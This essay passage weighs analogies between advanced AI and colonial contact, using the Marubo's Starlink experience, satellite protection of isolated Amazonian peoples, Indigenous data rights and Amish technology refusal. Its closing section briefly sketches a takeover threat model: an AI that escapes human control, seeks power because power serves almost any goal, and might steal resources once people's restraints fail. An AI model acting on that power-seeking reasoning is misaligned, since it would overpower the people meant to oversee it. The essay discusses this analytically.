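There is little scholarly work on how the comparison applies to AI. *The historical parallels*, a forum essay from May 2025, calls the AI field "mostly devoid of large-scale studies" of lessons from earlier technologies. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay from January 2026, matches historical cases, including the colonisation of Australia and the conquest of the Incas, to thirteen ways superintelligent AI could go wrong. These cases show that a small, capable group can take over a much larger society,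 but a list of disasters cannot show how often a large gap in power leads to disaster. Joe Carlsmith likes to explain the danger by comparing AI to a second advanced species on Earth, but calls this argument "very far from airtight logic".

The lawyer Francisco Lobo compares humanity to the Aztecs and the Māori on the eve of European contact, and in *The Silicon Conquistadors* he pictures the "ships of AI" approaching our shores. Such images are persuasive partly because people match two situations more easily when the things in them look alike, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. All these writers on AI focus mainly on conquest or on AI itself as the stronger party. Hardly anyone has compared AI in detail with a no-contact policy.

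### The comparison, feature by feature

| Feature of the Indigenous cases | Does AI share it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders did harm without meaning to | Yes | Developers cannot foresee every effect in places they do not know |
| The stronger party judged its own case and wanted something | Yes | Companies assess their own products and want customers, data and labour |
| The damage was permanent | Partly | A company can withdraw a product, but a lost language may never return |
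| The weaker party could not give informed consent | Partly | Asking is safe, but the effects are hard to predict |
| Some outsiders ignored every rule | Yes | Criminals can misuse public systems or run copied ones |
| Infection struck people of all ages at once | No | AI has many different effects, and most are not fatal |
| The group lived apart and avoided outsiders | Rarely | Most poorer societies are connected and can speak for themselves |
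| Guards could keep the danger out | Sometimes | A ban can block an app but not climate change, foreign competition or war |

A strict no-contact rule makes sense only when contact can spread infection, the group lives apart, and someone can guard the boundary. With AI, all three conditions are usually absent, so the comparison usually doesn't support such a rule, however many other features the two cases share. Those shared features support more modest conclusions, such as not letting the stronger side decide alone whether its help is safe.

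Technology can do terrible damage without spreading disease. Cocks gives the example of Māori tribes that acquired muskets from Europeans and immediately used them against other tribes. The muskets gave one side of an old rivalry an advantage, whether or not the traders wanted a war. An AI company could do the same by selling surveillance tools to one party in a land dispute. But the example is a poor argument for abstaining, because a tribe that refused muskets would still have had neighbours with muskets.

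The comparison is closest where the stronger party judges its own conduct. The state that ran the attraction fronts wanted land for highways, and it also decided whether contact was safe. AI companies decide when their systems are ready and then profit from releasing them. But the companies want something different from the weaker party. Lobo describes people who exchange personal data for digital services, and underpaid workers in Kenya and Colombia who process data for AI companies. Ranchers could profit if the Kawahiva disappeared, while a company needs its users to stay alive and keep paying. That is an improvement, but it also gives the company a reason to keep users dependent, as FUNAI's station heads kept Indigenous people dependent by controlling the ammunition.

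Consent is easier to obtain from societies affected by AI than from uncontacted peoples. An AI company can hold a public meeting without risking an epidemic, so the Inter-American Court's reason for replacing consultation with a rule about how officials decide does not apply to it. The company therefore has much less excuse than FUNAI for failing to consult the people affected.

People at the meeting may not be able to foresee the effects of what they agree to. Conitzer suggests that a superintelligent AI would have options that human concepts hardly fit, and asks by comparison how ants could have aligned humans with ants' interests, had they been in a position to try. Today's problem is milder. A village can agree to a translation app without knowing what it will do to the local school in ten years, but the company doesn't know either. By contrast, the officials who left axes on trails in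 the 1970s knew about the road. The company's ignorance makes deceit less likely, but even an honest briefing may leave out the most important effect.

Whether the damage is permanent depends partly on how long people have relied on a system. A clinic that has used diagnostic software for a month can go back to its old methods, but after fifteen years the nurses who knew those methods may have retired.

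Most societies are also long past first contact with the companies that make AI. The share of people worldwide who use the internet rose from 30 per cent in 2010 to 60 per cent in 2020, according to the forum essay *Is there a looming cultural omnicide?*. Many poorer countries want more access to AI, and refusing them for their own good would be more clearly paternalistic than anything FUNAI does. Indigenous peoples can also set their own terms for AI. An essay from the Stanford Humanities Center on whether AI is a new coloniser of Indigenous peoples refers to work on self-determination and Indigenous control of data.

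These societies may more closely resemble historical peoples who could bargain. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, another forum post, describes the Tlaxcala, who joined the Spanish against the Mexica, their old enemies in central Mexico. In return, the Tlaxcala won exemptions from tribute and the right to bear arms. The post leaves open whether those gains harmed other Indigenous peoples. It is fair to ask the same about any country that makes its own deal with an AI company.

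The last difference is that many effects of AI, unlike an infection, reach a society without anyone entering it. If data centres burn more gas, the extra warming affects the Mashco Piro's forest too. A translator whose country has banned AI can still lose her foreign clients to it. An army with AI-guided weapons can attack a neighbour that has none. A closed border does little against such effects, so a weaker society needs some influence over what happens elsewhere.

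### What would correspond to the epidemic?

A virgin-soil epidemic left almost nobody well enough to nurse the sick. A true counterpart in AI would have to overwhelm a community's ability to look after itself, not just cause harm.

AI could eliminate so many jobs at once that people in a community can no longer support each other. Suppose 60 of a town's 100 earners answer calls or translate documents for foreign companies. If six of them lose their jobs, relatives can help. If AI replaces all 60 within a year, many of those relatives are out of work too, and the shops lose their customers. To detect this, researchers would need to record household incomes beforehand and follow everyone afterwards, including families who move away. Leaving those families out would repeat the mistake of asking only survivors what they thought of contact.

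Vulnerability to manipulation is the closest AI parallel to missing immunity. People who have never dealt with persuasive AI might be easier to deceive, just as people without antibodies were easier to infect. Researchers could test this by comparing new AI users with experienced users of the same age and income. If new users lose more money to AI-written scams, and the gap closes after a few years of use, then exposure protects people. If experience makes no difference, this part of the comparison doesn't hold.

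Dependence is harder to see while everything works. A clinic can test for it by switching the AI system off for a week and checking whether nurses treat patients as well as they did before it arrived. A single clinic that fails has a training problem, but if every clinic in a country fails and they all use the same supplier, the supplier's bankruptcy or a trade dispute could close them all at once.

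Language loss is slower. *Is there a looming cultural omnicide?* argues that online entertainment draws people away from local ways of life, and that AI models then learn from a web in which those cultures barely appear. The mechanism is plausible, but growth in internet use does not measure what happened to any language. Schools, roads and migration were displacing small languages long before AI.

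A fair test of AI's effect would compare similar villages that received it at different times. Suppose the share of children who speak the local language at home falls from 80 to 70 per cent in villages with AI, and from 78 to 72 per cent over the same years in villages without it. AI would then account for about four percentage points of the ten-point fall, and the rest would probably have happened anyway. The estimate would be unreliable if the villages with AI also got a new road, since the road could have caused some of the difference. An influenza epidemic is obvious within days, but this kind of loss might take a generation to confirm, and the last fluent speakers could be dead by then.

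Writers who compare AI with colonial contact have not made such measurements. The idea that AI could harm a society as measles harmed the Hitnü is therefore still a hypothesis, though it has several plausible mechanisms. The Amazonian death rates are not a sound basis for estimating the danger.

### Does sustained care favour gradual introduction?

Death rates fell over the decades after contact, and nearly everyone survived in the few cases where carers stayed. One might conclude from this that communities should meet AI gradually and with support instead of avoiding it.

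Part of that inference is sound. If AI harms people through lost income or fraud, then money, training and good advice should help, as food and nursing did after contact. Unlike first contact, AI also allows a trial. A school, for example, can use a system for one term and then stop.

However, death rates also fell because survivors became immune. Immunity to measles lasts for life, but AI companies replace their systems every few months, so someone who has learned to recognise this year's fake voices may be fooled by next year's. A live vaccine works because a weakened virus prepares the body for the full-strength one, but nobody has shown that a limited AI tool prepares a community for a powerful one.

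A company may also withdraw its support, by ending a free service or closing its local office, as abruptly as the missionaries left the Yora. Suppose, for illustration, that introducing a system with good support seriously harms 2 per cent of households, or 20 per cent if the support ends early. Keeping the system out harms 5 per cent, for instance through illnesses that nobody diagnoses. If s is the chance that support ends early, introduction harms 2 + 18s per cent of households on average, which is less than 5 per cent only if s is below one in six. FUNAI's budgets and staffing suggest that outsiders often cannot promise support that reliable.

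New knowledge has sometimes spread between societies without catastrophe. The Psychologist describes a model of contact in which ideas filter into another culture over centuries, as Arabic numerals did into Europe. But nobody forced European merchants to adopt the numerals, and they could keep using the old ones while they learned. A community has something like that freedom if it can refuse an AI system, limit it or try it in one school, but not if its government has already replaced the local office with a chatbot.

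The evidence about care also comes entirely from groups that outsiders had already reached. It shows how to reduce harm after contact, not whether the contact was justified. It supports helping communities that have asked for AI or cannot avoid its effects. It gives no reason to bring AI to people who have refused it, least of all to isolated peoples, whom a visiting technician could infect with a disease.

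## How should governments and companies with advanced AI treat small communities today?

Governments and companies with advanced AI should help when a community asks, keep helping for as long as the effects last, and make sure that people who refuse can still reach a doctor or a school. Isolated peoples need a stricter rule, because outsiders cannot safely go in to ask what they want.

One of the best-documented recent cases concerns satellite internet among a people already in contact with the wider society. Most AI services reach remote villages over the same connection, and satellite internet raises the same questions as AI about who asks, who pays and who can refuse.

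### How Starlink reached the Marubo

About 2,000 Marubo live in villages along the Ituí river, in Brazil's Javari Valley. Rubber tappers reached them in the late nineteenth century, and decades of violence and disease followed. Jack Nicas of The New York Times visited them in April 2024 for a story that the NZ Herald republished.

The Marubo had asked for the internet themselves. Their leaders took the idea to Enoque Marubo, who had lived in both the forest and the city. He and Flora Dutra, a Brazilian activist, wrote to more than 100 members of Congress asking for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, but nobody replied. They then sent a 50-second video to Allyson Reneau, a motivational speaker in Oklahoma, who bought 20 antennas for about $15,000. Men carried the antennas through the forest on their backs, and the villages went online in September 2023.

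Enoque thinks the connection helps most in emergencies. A person bitten by a venomous snake may need a helicopter. The Marubo used to call for one by amateur radio, passing the message from village to village. Now they can reach the authorities at once, and Enoque said this had already saved lives. Teachers also share lessons between villages, and families talk to relatives far away.

Other Amazonian communities use the internet to report invaders. Nara Baré, who headed an alliance of Indigenous organisations in the Brazilian Amazon, told the Associated Press in a story on paNOW that technology had been the main tool for pressing the government to act in the Xipaia territory. Federal prosecutors have set up a website where people can report crimes and upload pictures. Previously, people had to make a long and expensive trip to a city to report a crime.

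The problems among the Marubo also came quickly. At first people spent so long online that they neglected hunting, fishing and planting. Parents worried about violent games, and young people met strangers on social networks. Alfredo Marubo, the leader of a rival association of villages, said young men were sharing pornographic videos in group chats. He also feared that the Marubo, who pass on their history by word of mouth, would stop talking to one another. Tsainama Marubo, aged 73, thought the young had become lazy and things had got worse, but then added, "But please don't take our internet away."

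The leaders responded by limiting internet access to two hours each morning, five each evening, and all day on Sundays, or at most 66 of the 168 hours in a week. A snakebite can happen while the internet is off, so the timetable is safe only if somebody can turn on an antenna in an emergency.

Nobody measured any of these effects. Enoque, who had brought the antennas, gave no count of the lives saved, and Alfredo was his political rival. Tsainama's answer is harder to dismiss, because she disliked much of what the internet had done and still wanted to keep it. A health service could check Enoque's claim by comparing helicopter response times before and after September 2023.

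### The dispute over the press coverage

Many readers learned about the Marubo from headlines that called them addicted to pornography. Nicas had not written that, and he published a second article to deny the claim. But his first article had described a "tiny, closed civilisation" that suddenly opened to the world, which was also misleading.

The Marubo had been using the internet for years before Starlink arrived, according to 404 Media's *‘Remote’ Amazonian Tribes Have Been Using the Internet for a Long Time*. Many families keep a second home in the town of Atalaia do Norte, where their children go to school and get online. The anthropologist Javier Ruedas, who visited the villages several times between 1997 and 2009, said that in 2009 Marubo elders were already worried about pornography and overuse of devices. He considers Starlink's arrival the result of decades of planning by the Marubo,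 who had earlier brought in radios and boat motors.

This history makes a simple comparison of life before and after Starlink less reliable, because the antennas worsened an existing problem and brought it into the villages. The history also strengthens the Marubo's claim to decide for themselves, since they knew much more about the internet than an isolated group could know about towns. Enoque wrote on Instagram that people who want to keep Indigenous people away from technology ignore their "fundamental right" to decide their own futures.

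In May 2025 the Marubo Tribe of the Javari Valley, Enoque and Dutra sued The New York Times, TMZ and Yahoo for at least $180 million each. They said the Times had portrayed the Marubo as unable to handle basic exposure to the internet. A Los Angeles judge dismissed the case against the Times and TMZ that September, according to The Independent's *Judge dismisses Indigenous Amazon tribe's lawsuit against the New York Times* (2025). She found that the Times article had not called the tribe addicted and that TMZ had contributed to an existing public debate. She accepted that some people might reasonably find the coverage insensitive or disparaging, but declined to rule on that.

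Nicas wrote that he spent a week with the Marubo, but according to the lawsuit he was in the village for less than 48 hours. Both could be true, because he visited more than one village. The Marubo had asked for antennas and became famous for something most of them had not done. An AI company that publishes a cheerful case study about a village could do similar damage, so the village should be able to read and correct it before publication.

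### Watching the forest without exposing its people

Nineteen of the Javari Valley's 26 peoples live in isolation, but researchers can use satellites to look for threats to their land. Eos (2025) describes a team from Brazil and the United States that mapped four decades of fires in the valley and up to 200 kilometres around it. The forest inside the valley has mostly resisted fire, but the area burned each year around it has risen sharply. Small paths and repeated burns match known routes of illegal loggers and poachers. The researchers checked some of these signs on the ground, but only outside the territory.

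Satellites can cover far more land than any patrol. Between January and September 2024, they detected more than 10,000 hot spots in 67 Brazilian territories and protected areas with isolated groups, over three times the long-term average. A severe drought probably explains part of the increase, so the figure does not measure invasions.

AI helps people sort through this many images and decide where to look. Mongabay's *AI is a double-edged sword for Indigenous stewardship, say U.N. experts* (2026) reports that Indigenous forest agents in the Katukina/Kaxinawá reserve, in Acre, use AI to fight deforestation. A forecasting tool from Microsoft and the Brazilian nonprofit Imazon ranks their reserve among the five at greatest risk. Siã Shanenawa, one of the 21 agents, said his people are safer when they can detect someone taking wood or setting a fire.

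Satellite evidence can also reveal a government's mistakes. MAAP's *Expansion of illegal gold mining in the Xingu Basin* (2026) uses the online monitoring tool Amazon Mining Watch to show that the Kuruaya territory has lost 33 hectares of forest to mining, four of them in 2025. The mine lies inside an officially registered gold concession, although Brazil's constitution does not allow such concessions on Indigenous land. MAAP also covers the Baú territory, where isolated Purô people live. Naming Baú does little to expose them because the territory covers 1.5 million hectares.

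A more detailed map of a small community's land would put the community at risk. Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, a Mbororo woman from Chad and former chair of the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, warned in a study that drones, satellites and mapping tools can reveal sacred sites and other sensitive places if nobody consults the people who live there. The Santa Fe Institute described a study that used satellite images to estimate the populations of five isolated villages in Brazil. Such images also show where people live, and a missionary could use that information to plan a visit.

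Finding a village in satellite images used to require training and patience. A capable AI system could search the whole Amazon for longhouses and gardens and give the results to someone who has neither. Developers should therefore refuse requests to locate isolated people, or to plan a landing like Mykhailo Polyakov's on North Sentinel Island, unless the user works for a body responsible for protecting these people. That would stop casual visitors, but not a determined group running its own copy of an open model.

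Keeping everything secret has a cost too, because officials who want to open the forest can then deny that anyone lives there. In January 2025 FUNAI released photographs of isolated people in the Massaco and Kawahiva territories, as Brazil Reports' *Protecting the uncontacted* (2025) describes. Pictures like these make denial harder without showing the way to a village. A sensible system would share different kinds of information with different people:

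| Information | Who should see it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Fires and mines at the edge of a territory | Everyone | Small, if the map leaves out villages |
| Paths and new clearings inside it | FUNAI and trained Indigenous patrols | A patrol mistakes a garden for a loggers' camp |
| Houses, gardens and seasonal movements | A few specialists, with prosecutors and an Indigenous organisation able to check the records | Missionaries, traffickers or tourists find the people |

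A future head of FUNAI might want to hide the evidence. With the outside check in the last row, Indigenous organisations and prosecutors could show a court that the evidence existed.

If an AI system mistakes isolated people's garden for an invaders' camp, sending a patrol there could cause the contact that the monitoring is supposed to prevent. Suppose that in one year invaders make 40 clearings in a territory and isolated people clear ten gardens. If the system flags 90 per cent of the invaders' clearings and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the gardens, it produces 38 alerts, two of them for gardens. If every alert automatically sent out a patrol, patrols would walk into isolated people's gardens twice that year. A specialist should check every alert before a patrol is sent, and when the specialist is unsure, the patrol should wait at the access routes.

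Alerts also need people who can act on them. Cameron Ellis of Rainforest Foundation US told Mongabay that it takes people, not just technology, to protect forests. Agência Brasil (2025) reports that not all of FUNAI's field staff are able to work with uncontacted peoples.

The isolated people have not agreed to be watched. Monitoring is still defensible because it needs no contact and helps keep intruders out, but those reasons do not justify other uses. *Artificial intelligence, Cyber Statecraft, and Amazonian security*, a 2026 paper, examines how the Brazilian Air Force combines AI with radar. If images taken for defence also show a longhouse, the military should pass them to the specialists and keep no separate map of isolated villages.

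### What Indigenous organisations ask for

Contacted peoples can speak for themselves about AI, and in UN forums they have mostly asked for more access and more control. In its *Draft report* (2025), the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues recommended that UN bodies working on AI include Indigenous peoples. In July 2026 another UN body, the Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, held a panel on AI in Geneva. Its chair mentioned the revival of Indigenous languages among AI's opportunities, according to the United Nations transcript.

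The most detailed demands came from the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus' *EMRIP19* (2026), in which Alexyss McClellan-Ufugusuku, an Uchinaanchu from the Ryukyu islands, said that others were already collecting her peoples' languages, oral histories and faces for AI without their consent. She objected to treating a ticked box as free, prior and informed consent, which means agreement given without pressure, before a project starts, by people who understand it. She argued that when knowledge belongs to a whole people, that people must decide on its use under its own customary law. But she also complained that many communities lack reliable internet, and asked for funding for technology they control.

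At the same session, the European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) also described AI as an opportunity to revive languages. The Expert Mechanism (EMRIP) had already studied consent and data in *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), which treats data as part of self-determination. None of these documents obliges a company to do anything. A concept note from UN DESA, the UN's department for economic and social affairs, raises the concern that the technology industry also discusses rules for AI in private, where Indigenous peoples take little part.

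The CARE principles turn these demands into rules for handling data. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and organisations, published them in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under them, a company that wanted to record Marubo songs would have to show how the Marubo would gain, let them decide who could use the recordings, report to them on what it did, and consider harms to later generations. The principles do not specify which association speaks for the Marubo, which is what Enoque and Alfredo disagreed about.

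Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has put similar ideas into practice. In 2018 it asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to read phrases aloud. About 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours in ten days, and Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognition software. It controls access to the data under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and has refused to hand the data to outside companies.

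Volunteers recorded their voices because they knew the organisation that would keep the recordings, so there is a practical argument for Indigenous control as well as a moral one. A smaller people would find this approach harder to copy. The 300 hours of recordings come to about seven minutes per volunteer. At that rate, 500 Marubo adults would record less than 60 hours, and they would still need engineers. Lars Ailo Bongo, who leads a Sámi AI laboratory in northern Europe, told Mongabay that Sámi developers want to do this work but Sámi organisations cannot afford to hire them.

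A licence also cannot protect recordings that someone else has already copied. In 2023 members of Te Hiku's team criticised OpenAI for training its speech system, Whisper, on Māori audio without explaining where the audio came from or who had agreed to its use.

AI developers have made some promises relevant to these questions. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to using its influence so that highly capable AI benefits everyone. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, its Claude models should help people on their own terms and be wary of flattening the world's diversity. If Claude does this, a Marubo teacher should get a lesson that suits her pupils instead of one written for children in São Paulo. But the constitution mainly concerns how Claude behaves, and neither document gives a community a way to refuse a product or withdraw its recordings. A company could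 therefore keep both promises in every conversation and still train on songs that nobody agreed to share.

### What withholding AI would cost

Fear of repeating colonial contact could lead governments to keep AI from people who would benefit from it. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) warns in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) that AI could widen the gaps between countries in income, health and skills, mainly because countries start from such different positions. Two in three people already use AI in some rich economies, compared with about 5 per cent in many poor countries, according to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*.

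The title of UNDP's report refers to the nineteenth century. UNDP recounts that in 1800 most countries were poor and had similar incomes, but by 1900 the industrial powers were much richer than the rest and their people lived much longer. UNDP thinks AI could add about two percentage points to annual growth once countries use it widely. If one economy grew by 6 per cent a year and an otherwise identical one by 4 per cent, the first would be about 21 per cent larger after ten years.

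Some of the gains UNDP describes would matter a great deal in a village, such as flood forecasts in north-east India that are now twice as accurate and give people more time to leave. Other examples are weaker evidence of benefit. AI credit scoring in Mongolia has led to more than $70 million in loans to nearly 4,000 businesses, or roughly $17,500 each, but the borrowers have to repay the loans, and the total does not show whether they are better off. National growth is also a poor measure of how small communities are doing, because they can lose land to a mine while the economy grows.

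The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warned a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026 that these countries risk becoming dependent on foreign AI, some of it trained on their own data. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre asked for a share in building and governing AI, which is different from asking to be left alone.

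For communities already in contact, the access argument is strong enough that anyone who wants to withhold a useful system should have to justify doing so. The argument does not apply in the same way to isolated peoples, because delivering the system could kill them.

### Duties that fit the cases

Members of Congress could have answered the Marubo's letters and passed the request to FUNAI and the Indigenous health service, which could have checked the visitors for infection and arranged training. Instead, a stranger in Oklahoma answered, and Alfredo reported her and Dutra for entering the territory without proper permission. *Entradas sem autorização no Vale do Javari expõem Marubo a riscos sanitários* (Santos, 2026) reports that federal prosecutors opened an inquiry in September 2026 into foreigners, tourists and outside funders at a Marubo village on the upper Ituí. The prosecutors say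 that unauthorised visits can spread disease to isolated neighbours. Governments therefore have a duty to answer requests, partly because people who get no answer will look for help elsewhere.

A community must be free to refuse a technology, and any request for it has to come from the people who will live with the result. In 2024 Reneau brought four more antennas at Enoque's request, two of them for the Korubo, who number fewer than 150 and still have relatives in isolation. Enoque could speak for his own association but not for the Korubo. Before anyone installed the Korubo's antennas, health workers they already knew should have explained what the internet had done among the Marubo and asked the Korubo whether they wanted it.

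The philosopher Getty Lustila, a member of the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma, sees hidden paternalism in outsiders who assume that a community needs their help. In *As the internet reaches the Brazilian Amazon*, he recommends that outsiders and the community first discuss, as equals, whether the help is necessary. He admits that this is difficult because outsiders "hold the cards" when they know more. Companies can share some of that knowledge. For example, before a village chooses an AI system, its leaders could spend a week in a village that has used one for a year, without a salesperson present.

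Nobody who gains from a system should be the only judge of whether it works. Among the Marubo, Enoque and Dutra had promoted the antennas, Alfredo led the opposition, and SpaceX earns money from subscriptions. An assessor whom both associations accept could record emergency response times, school attendance and money lost to scams, and report to a meeting of all the villages. The company could help pay for the assessment but should not choose the assessor. The villages would then make the decision, because an assessor who could overrule them would be another outsider telling them how to live.

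Satellite internet lets villages report illegal miners, but it also helps the miners avoid the police. By 2024 Starlink had 66,000 contracts in the Brazilian Amazon, and Dialogue Earth reports that illegal miners use high-speed internet even on Yanomami land. A company that sells to both groups should disconnect a terminal when investigators trace it to an illegal mine. It also needs an appeal process, because it could cut off a clinic if the location is wrong. AI companies have a similar duty to cut off customers who use their systems to find unguarded land or forge permits. Governments still have to enforce the law, since companies cannot arrest anyone.

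Introducing technology in steps works only if people can still reverse them. The Marubo leaders could cut the hours of internet access, but within nine months Enoque was saying they could not live without it. Keeping the old radios in repair and using them one day a month would show whether the villages could still call a helicopter if the internet failed. Some steps cannot be reversed. Nobody can recall a published map of an isolated village, and removing one people's songs from a trained model is difficult and may be impossible. Companies should get consent for such uses before they collect any data, and should not collect or use isolated peoples' data except to protect them.

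Reneau and Dutra provided antennas, but none of the Marubo whom Nicas interviewed had received the training that Enoque and Dutra planned. If training, repairs and advice cost $20,000 a year, ten years of support would cost $200,000, more than 13 times as much as the antennas. A strict duty to fund all of that in advance would have stopped Reneau from helping, and someone with a snake bite might have died waiting for a radio message to get through. Richer givers should therefore have a duty to provide more support. A private donor should warn people about what she cannot pay for, while SpaceX or the Brazilian government could afford the full ten years. When a company closes a service, it should pay for its users to switch to another.

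The last duty is to protect people who refuse a new technology. If the health service took emergency calls only over WhatsApp, Alfredo's villages could refuse Starlink only by giving up the helicopter, so their consent would mean little. The service should keep answering the radio as long as any village relies on it. Running two systems costs more, though not much for a people of 2,000. Schools and benefit offices should likewise keep a person for people to talk to, at least until everyone affected has agreed to a replacement. It is harder to say whether a whole society could refuse AI for generations.

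People who share water with a planned data centre need a say in whether it is built, even if none of them will ever use its AI, because refusing the service would not protect their water. Mongabay reports that farmers in Thailand's Chonburi and Rayong provinces, where water is already short, fear that new data centres will make the shortage worse. Kate Finn, an Osage citizen who directs the Tallgrass Institute, says that Indigenous peoples around the world consistently ask for their consent to be respected before data centres are built on their land.

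## Could a society stay apart from advanced AI for generations?

A society could probably live without advanced AI for generations, but only as long as much richer neighbours left it room to do so. The prospects are worse if the stronger party is an AI system and the weaker one is all of humanity, because nobody has shown what would make such a system hold back.

The gap between a country that refuses AI and one that embraces it could grow very fast. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) think growth rates could rise by several orders of magnitude, which means at least a hundredfold, if machines far surpassed people and could do almost all their work, including research. Even if the rise were only tenfold, and two equal economies grew by 3 and 30 per cent a year, the second would be about 340 times as large as the first after 25 years. The first country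 would be twice as rich as before, and its people might be content, but their neighbours could outbid them for anything on sale.

### What would the refusers need?

A society that wanted to stay apart from advanced AI for generations would need land that nobody can sell. A farmer can refuse to use a tractor all his life, but if buyers hundreds of times richer want his field, one bad harvest or one heir tempted by the money is enough for his family to lose it. Ecuador's closed zone for the Tagaeri and Taromenane is a better model than private ownership, because the zone has no owner who could sell it.

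They would also depend on a protector that uses the technology they reject, because people without AI could not hold off an army that has it. The Sentinelese depend on India's coast guard in much the same way.

Money is a smaller problem, at least at first. Bostrom and colleagues note that human work would keep its value where customers prefer handmade goods, so refusers might make a living selling furniture or cheese. If they needed more, the richer society could give them a fixed share of its income, which would grow as that income grew. A fixed payment would soon fall far behind what everyone else had.

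Medicine is harder to give up. Bostrom and colleagues think technology might free people from the limits of ageing soon after machines surpass humans. An adult may refuse that for herself, but it is less clear that she may refuse it for her daughter. Courts in many countries already order blood transfusions for children whose parents refuse them on religious grounds.

### The Amish

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, refuse much of modern technology, yet their population has roughly doubled in twenty years to more than 400,000. Each church district, usually a few dozen families, sets its own rules after considering how a device would affect the community. Many districts ban telephones from the house but allow one in an outside shed. Members may ride in a neighbour's car but not own one, and they go to hospital when they are ill. A district could treat AI the same way, letting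 members see a doctor who uses it but keeping it out of the home.

The Amish depend on a much stronger state to maintain their way of life. They are pacifists and rely on American police and soldiers for their safety. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* that Amish parents could take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14, although state law required attendance until 16. Their record of supporting themselves and obeying the law helped their case. Judges and voters might be less generous to a community that needed outside money in every generation.

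About 85 per cent of Amish children join the church as adults. They have seen cars and telephones all their lives, so they know much more about what they are refusing than an isolated people could. But leaving is hard. Families may shun a member who leaves after baptism, and eight years of school prepare people poorly for most jobs. Some of the 85 per cent might leave if it were easier.

Even a modest rate of departure adds up over generations. If couples have two children each and 85 per cent of the children stay, each generation is 15 per cent smaller than the last, and after ten generations only a fifth of the society is left. To keep its numbers steady, the society would need about 2.35 children per couple. Amish couples have far more, often six or above, but a population that doubles every twenty years is 32 times as large after a century. The Amish buy farms in new counties as they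 grow, whereas a society confined to a reserve would run out of land.

### The sealed congregation

Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, has imagined a religious community that uses AI to avoid losing any members. He assumes that neither AI systems nor a small group of people seizes power, and that everyone has enough to live on. In his scenario, governments don't require AI systems to show people other points of view, but they also don't give communities complete freedom to shut those views out.

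In this world a pastor asks an AI system how his congregation can keep its faith. The system recommends content filters, lessons that prepare children to resist doubt, and ways to monitor the children. AI can also write ten thousand novels that suit the church, teach university-level calculus without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives. If medicine ends ageing as well, the elders who made the rules may still be enforcing them a thousand years later. Shlegeris pictures a homeschooling group in the year 3000 whose children still learn that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

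The parents in Shlegeris's story have good reason to be afraid. Today only the very rich are worth a skilled manipulator's time, but cheap AI could study anyone and work out how to influence them. Shlegeris also doubts that most believers would give up their faith because a clever AI disagreed with it, and expects them to switch to another AI instead.

The congregation relies on AI for its schools, books and defences, so it has not refused AI. Its filter restrains the congregation's own children, who cannot decide to leave for something they have never heard of. Brazil's no-contact rule restrains outsiders instead, and the Awá could walk out to Tawari when they chose.

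Some readers thought outside AI systems would get through to an isolated society. One speculated that nobody would sell a chatbot that stops its users from ever talking to an honest one, so most people would eventually meet an honest system that cared about them and would patiently help them out of a bad situation. The reply was that parents could reasonably want an AI system to supervise any conversation between their child and an unfamiliar chatbot. A filter strict enough to stop a swindler would probably stop the honest system too.

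The story is a thought experiment, and Shlegeris is not confident that events will go this way. Its least certain assumption is that AI could keep a community completely closed, since closed communities have always lost some members to curiosity, love affairs and quarrels. A filter that worked nine times out of ten would still let a determined teenager learn a lot.

### A group's claim and a child's claim

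Other people discussing such futures defended a right to go on living an ordinary life. One proposed that any just utopia should have an opt-out, so that nobody ends up worse off than before. But it is unclear whose wishes should count. A commenter suggested asking what someone would want if they understood all the options. For a newborn, the answer would nearly always be the wider world, but for an adult raised in the community it rarely would be. An outsider would therefore take away every child or none, depending on which answer they followed.

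The same problem came up in the *Yoder* case. Only one of the three teenagers involved had testified that she did not want to go to high school. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the court had not heard from the other two. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, writing about such cases in 1980, argued that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that adults should not close off choices a child could make for herself once she grows up.

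Every upbringing closes off some futures. Growing up Amish makes it harder to become a physicist, just as growing up in a city makes it harder to become Amish. So it is fair for a group to raise its children in its own way of life, but it has a much weaker claim to hide that other ways exist or to punish anyone who leaves.

A child in a society that refuses advanced AI should learn roughly what people outside have and what their medicine can do, and she should be able to talk privately with an outsider from time to time. In a dispute over homeschooling, one commenter proposed regular visits to isolated households, or at least a check for past abuse before parents withdraw a child from school. Another replied that parents have a natural right to educate their children without such scrutiny. That objection has some force against inspecting lessons, but much less against checking that a child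 is safe and knows she can leave.

Leaving also takes money, somewhere to live and several years of schooling. The richer society should provide these, and could do so easily if it were hundreds of times as rich. People who leave should be free to visit and to move back.

The outside world would have to restrain itself too. If companies could use their most persuasive systems on a sixteen-year-old during her first week away, her decision to stay would show little about what she wanted. The outsider who meets her should be a person with nothing to gain from her choice. (None of this can apply to isolated peoples yet, because the visitor could infect them.)

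### When humanity is the weaker party

All these arrangements assume that people control the AI. If an AI system escaped human control and became far more capable than people, humanity would be in something like the position of an isolated people in the Amazon. But humanity has an advantage because, as Carlsmith points out, people get to build the AI, whereas the Panará had no part in shaping Brazil.

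Such a system could take control without hating anyone. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carlsmith said that power is useful for many different values, almost by definition. An AI system with nearly any large goal would therefore have a reason to acquire power.

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) argues that even an AI that cares nothing for people might not take everything they have. In his model, the AI needs zinc, which people own, and it can buy or steal it. He then weakens the people's position step by step.

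| People's position | What restrains the AI | When the restraint fails |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Fines, or limits on its electricity and computing power | Punishment costs people more than the theft does |
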